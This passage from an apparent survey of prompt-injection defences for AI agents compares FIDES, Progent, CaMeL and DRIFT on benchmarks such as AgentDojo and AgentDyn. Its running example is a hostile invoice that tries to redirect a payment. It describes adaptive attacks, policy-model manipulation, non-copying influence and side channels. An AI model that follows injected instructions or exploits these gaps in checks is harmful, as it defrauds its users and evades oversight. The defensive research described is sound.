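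Nobody can reliably trace which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything the model read. Before each tool call, ordinary code applies two rules. A call with serious consequences must come from trusted data, and everyone who receives data from a call must have permission to read it.

With an ordinary agent, the first rule would block almost everything useful. Once the model had read one invoice, all its later output would be untrusted, so it could not pay anyone. FIDES avoids this by hiding data in a variable when showing it to the model would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The model would see the register entry for O'Brien but only a variable name in place of the invoice text. The main model can query a quarantined model about the hidden text and require an answer of a particular type. The type becomes part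 of the answer's label, so a policy can let the agent act on an untrusted yes or no but not on an untrusted sentence.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. None succeeded when they added the checks, either to the ordinary agent or to FIDES. The difference was in how many tasks each agent could complete when nobody was attacking it:

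| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The policy was meant to block some of the lost tasks. Several banking tasks, for instance, asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In other cases GPT-4o confused the variable names. A stronger model, o1, raised completion in the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

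The result of zero successful attacks depended on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a company has no list of the places where hostile text will appear.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call before it runs. A Progent policy is a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For example, a rule might allow `send_money` only to a particular account and for at most 900 euros. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message so that the agent can try another way to complete the task.

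Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay O'Brien, the first policy might allow only a search of the supplier register. Once the search returns an account number, the model would propose allowing a payment to that account.

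A hostile document could influence these proposals. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can determine whether one logical condition implies another, to compare the old policy P with the proposed policy P′. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Lowering a payment limit from 900 to 500 euros passes this test, but adding permission to pay an account fails it and needs approval. On AgentDojo, only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

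The solver does not determine whether a new permission is correct. A proposal to pay the account in the register and one to pay the account on the PDF both add a permission, and whoever approves them has to notice the difference. Progent keeps no record of where an argument came from. Narisetty and colleagues suggest adding one, but point out that a check limited to tools' inputs and outputs can't detect how the model turned an outsider's text into an argument.

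On AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, and the agent remained about as useful. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every proposed expansion to represent a careless user, so the solver blocked nothing and the low rates came from the policy model's rules. The first policy, left unchanged, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the rate fell to zero.

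*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that Progent's policy updates still depend on a language model to filter malicious instructions out of tool results. The solver resolves this problem only if someone refuses the bad expansions. The paper also notes that Progent does not address attacks on the agent's text output, and Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. For example, if the bookkeeper asks the agent to choose the best supplier, a supplier with a misleading catalogue can still get the order.

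### Adaptive tests

The developers' own results for FIDES and Progent described above came from fixed attacks, the kind of test that had made Spotlighting and other model-level defences look strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published a test of Progent with an attack designed to influence its policy-writing model. They ran the whole study three times and averaged the attack success rates:

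| Environment | Undefended | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent passed, but the test was easy. The researchers used one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the agent and to write the policies, and tested only eight user tasks in each environment. They wrote a single attack template by hand and did not optimise it. The workspace agent ignored the injections even without a defence, so only the other two environments provide evidence. The adaptive attack may also have done worse because the wording intended for the policy model made the request to the agent less forceful. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle, though they state the test's limits clearly.

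With this model, the defence also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

Ma and colleagues tested more defences with an automated attacker that revised its text over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. With GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time against an undefended agent and 7.7% against Progent. PIGuard, a detector that had blocked every fixed attack, let through 28.0% of these. Ma and colleagues argue that rewording an attack cannot defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct, because the policies depend on where data came from, not on its wording.

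Together, the two tests are reasonable evidence that checks outside the model resist attacks better than detectors do. They are weaker evidence of how well those checks would resist a determined attacker. Ma and colleagues' attacker did not know which defence was in use, whereas the attackers who broke most of the twelve earlier defences did. An attacker who knew the exact policy might achieve a goal using only calls the policy allows, and neither test included such an attack.

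The attack rates were also low partly because the agents were not allowed to do some work. Ma and colleagues found that attacks on undefended agents succeeded most often when the user let a document decide what the agent should do, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate for such requests was 87.5%, compared with at most 63.9% for more specific ones. Progent kept the rate low partly because, for many of these requests, its policy allowed only tools that read data.

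### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most of AgentDojo's tasks suit a defence that plans early. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it works. They built a harder benchmark with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, and combined these with injections to make 560 attack tests. The tasks take about seven steps on average, and each requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. For example, a checkout page may ask the agent to log in first.

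The table shows how many tasks agents completed when they were not under attack. DRIFT is a related defence that sets limits from an initial plan and uses a language model to judge departures from that plan.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |

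CaMeL also had an attack success rate of zero, but it completed no tasks, so the rate is little evidence of security. It failed because it had to fix its program before it had the information needed to plan the later steps. Progent let through fewer than 2% of attacks. Li and colleagues say that it had trouble assigning permissions among more than thirty tools, and that its mistakes accumulated until it blocked almost every useful tool.

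These models are old, and a better model for writing policies might improve Progent's results. A better model would help CaMeL less, since no model can plan for the contents of a page it hasn't seen. The researchers also told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how well the defences work when a person can approve exceptions. Three of the researchers had helped develop DRIFT, which kept the most usefulness of the three defences.

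Training the model to resist attacks gave a different balance between completing tasks and blocking attacks. Meta's SecAlign model completed 55.0% of the tasks, but 9.0% of the attacks succeeded. The attacks in this test were fixed, and SecAlign had already failed against adaptive ones.

The AgentDyn results matter less for the invoice agent than for a general assistant, because paying a known supplier takes the same few steps each month, and a programmer could write them down without any model. But finding out why half of O'Brien's order is late might take steps that depend on each reply.

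### Influence that copies no text

A document can change what an agent does without any of the document's words appearing in the tool call. Suppose an invoice says that the company's usual payment service is closed, and the agent switches to another. The account number and amount may still come from the register, so the labels on those values would not show that the invoice affected the payment.

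*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) introduces TaintBench, a benchmark that tests whether software can detect when outside content influences a sensitive tool call. It has 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks, and such influence occurs in half of them. In some, the content reaches the call in reworded form. In others, it affects only the choice of tool, or acts through memory in a later session.

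The NeuroTaint tool examines an agent's log after the agent has finished. It first searches each tool call for copied or reworded text from outside sources. If it finds none, it replaces a source with neutral text and uses a language model to predict whether the agent would still have made the call. It also saves source labels with each memory and restores them when the agent retrieves that memory.

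NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928, and FIDES had 0.522. F1 combines the share of reports that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The same researchers created NeuroTaint and the benchmark, and the comparison suits NeuroTaint's purpose better than that of FIDES. NeuroTaint tries to identify which documents influenced a call. FIDES, as Costa and colleagues designed it, does not need this information. If the model has read any untrusted text, FIDES marks its next decision as untrusted and can block a payment whether or not the text affected it.

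This caution means that FIDES will also block calls that the document did not influence. NeuroTaint could help to identify those calls, but it relies on a language model's judgement. Its result also arrives after the call, so it can help to find a fraudulent payment but not to stop it.

The memory scenarios show a more practical gap. In one, an agent stores a confidential financial forecast and uses it in a report several days later. Labels that exist only while the program runs are lost when the first session ends, so the agent later treats the forecast as an ordinary note. Frameworks therefore have to save labels with the data, as Motwani's did with memories.

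### What an outsider can infer from the agent's behaviour

An agent can also reveal a secret through its choices. Suppose it emails O'Brien to ask for a discount only when another supplier's confidential price is lower. The email contains no secret, and every value in it may be labeled correctly, but O'Brien can infer from receiving it that another supplier charges less.

FIDES does not prevent this. Costa and colleagues prove that it satisfies explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data into places an outsider can see. Explicit secrecy does not cover what an outsider learns from the order of tool calls, their timing or the size of network messages. A stronger property, non-interference, would cover the agent's choices, but it would in effect forbid the agent to use any tool with publicly visible results after reading something secret, so the invoice agent could not email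 anyone after opening the price file.

CaMeL has the same kind of weakness. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its developers demonstrated two side channels, one through indirect dependencies between values and one through errors an attacker could trigger. The developers also discuss a timing channel, which their implementation reduces.

### Who writes the labels and policies

A perfect tracker still fails if the first label is wrong, as when the bookkeeper pastes a fraudulent email into the chat and the system labels it trusted. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the deployed form of FIDES, data that a developer forgets to label counts as trusted. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder preferred systems that deny access by default.

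Policies are harder to get right than labels because they have to express what the company wants. In the Microsoft paper *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES depend on predefined specifications, and ask where these come from. They propose extracting a profile of each agent's purpose from company policy, the agent's role and its developer's settings, in that order of priority. On a benchmark of 887 examples, the profile raised a classifier's average F1 score from 45% to 79% in sorting requests as legitimate, out of scope, abusive or malicious. The improvement is large, but the classifier still makes mistakes, so it can't provide the kind of guarantee that CaMeL's interpreter does.

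*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should pair automatic policy writing with formal verification, a mathematical proof that the policy enforces the intended limits. But someone first has to state those limits precisely. A proof could show that the invoice agent pays only accounts in the register, but not that the register is correct or that the bookkeeper never needs an exception.

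Even a short policy can block ordinary work. Jing tested a separate policy gate with 17 rules on 313 cases. The complete system reduced successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. Much of the protection came from an operating-system sandbox, without which 30.8% of attacks succeeded. Testing also exposed four mistakes in the gate's code that design reviews had missed. In one, the gate approved a description of an action but did not check that the file was unchanged before it ran. Jing fixed this by tying each approval to the file's exact contents.

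### Use outside the laboratory

Shi and colleagues, who developed Progent, connected it to LangChain, the OpenAI Agents SDK and OpenHands, a coding-agent product, and reduced attack success to around 1% in each. For the first two, they added Progent to the agent's code. For OpenHands, they sent model and tool traffic through a separate program, which requires no change to the agent but cannot check built-in tools that bypass it. These experiments show that the design can work with existing software, but not that the companies behind that software have adopted it. The mention of a deployed FIDES is evidence that label tracking is used outside research, but it doesn't show how many agents use it.

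Developers can already run simpler checks on tool calls, for example with the hooks in Anthropic's agent framework. Like a Progent rule, a hook that compared each account number with the one on file would stop a payment to the fraudster's account without tracking where the number came from.
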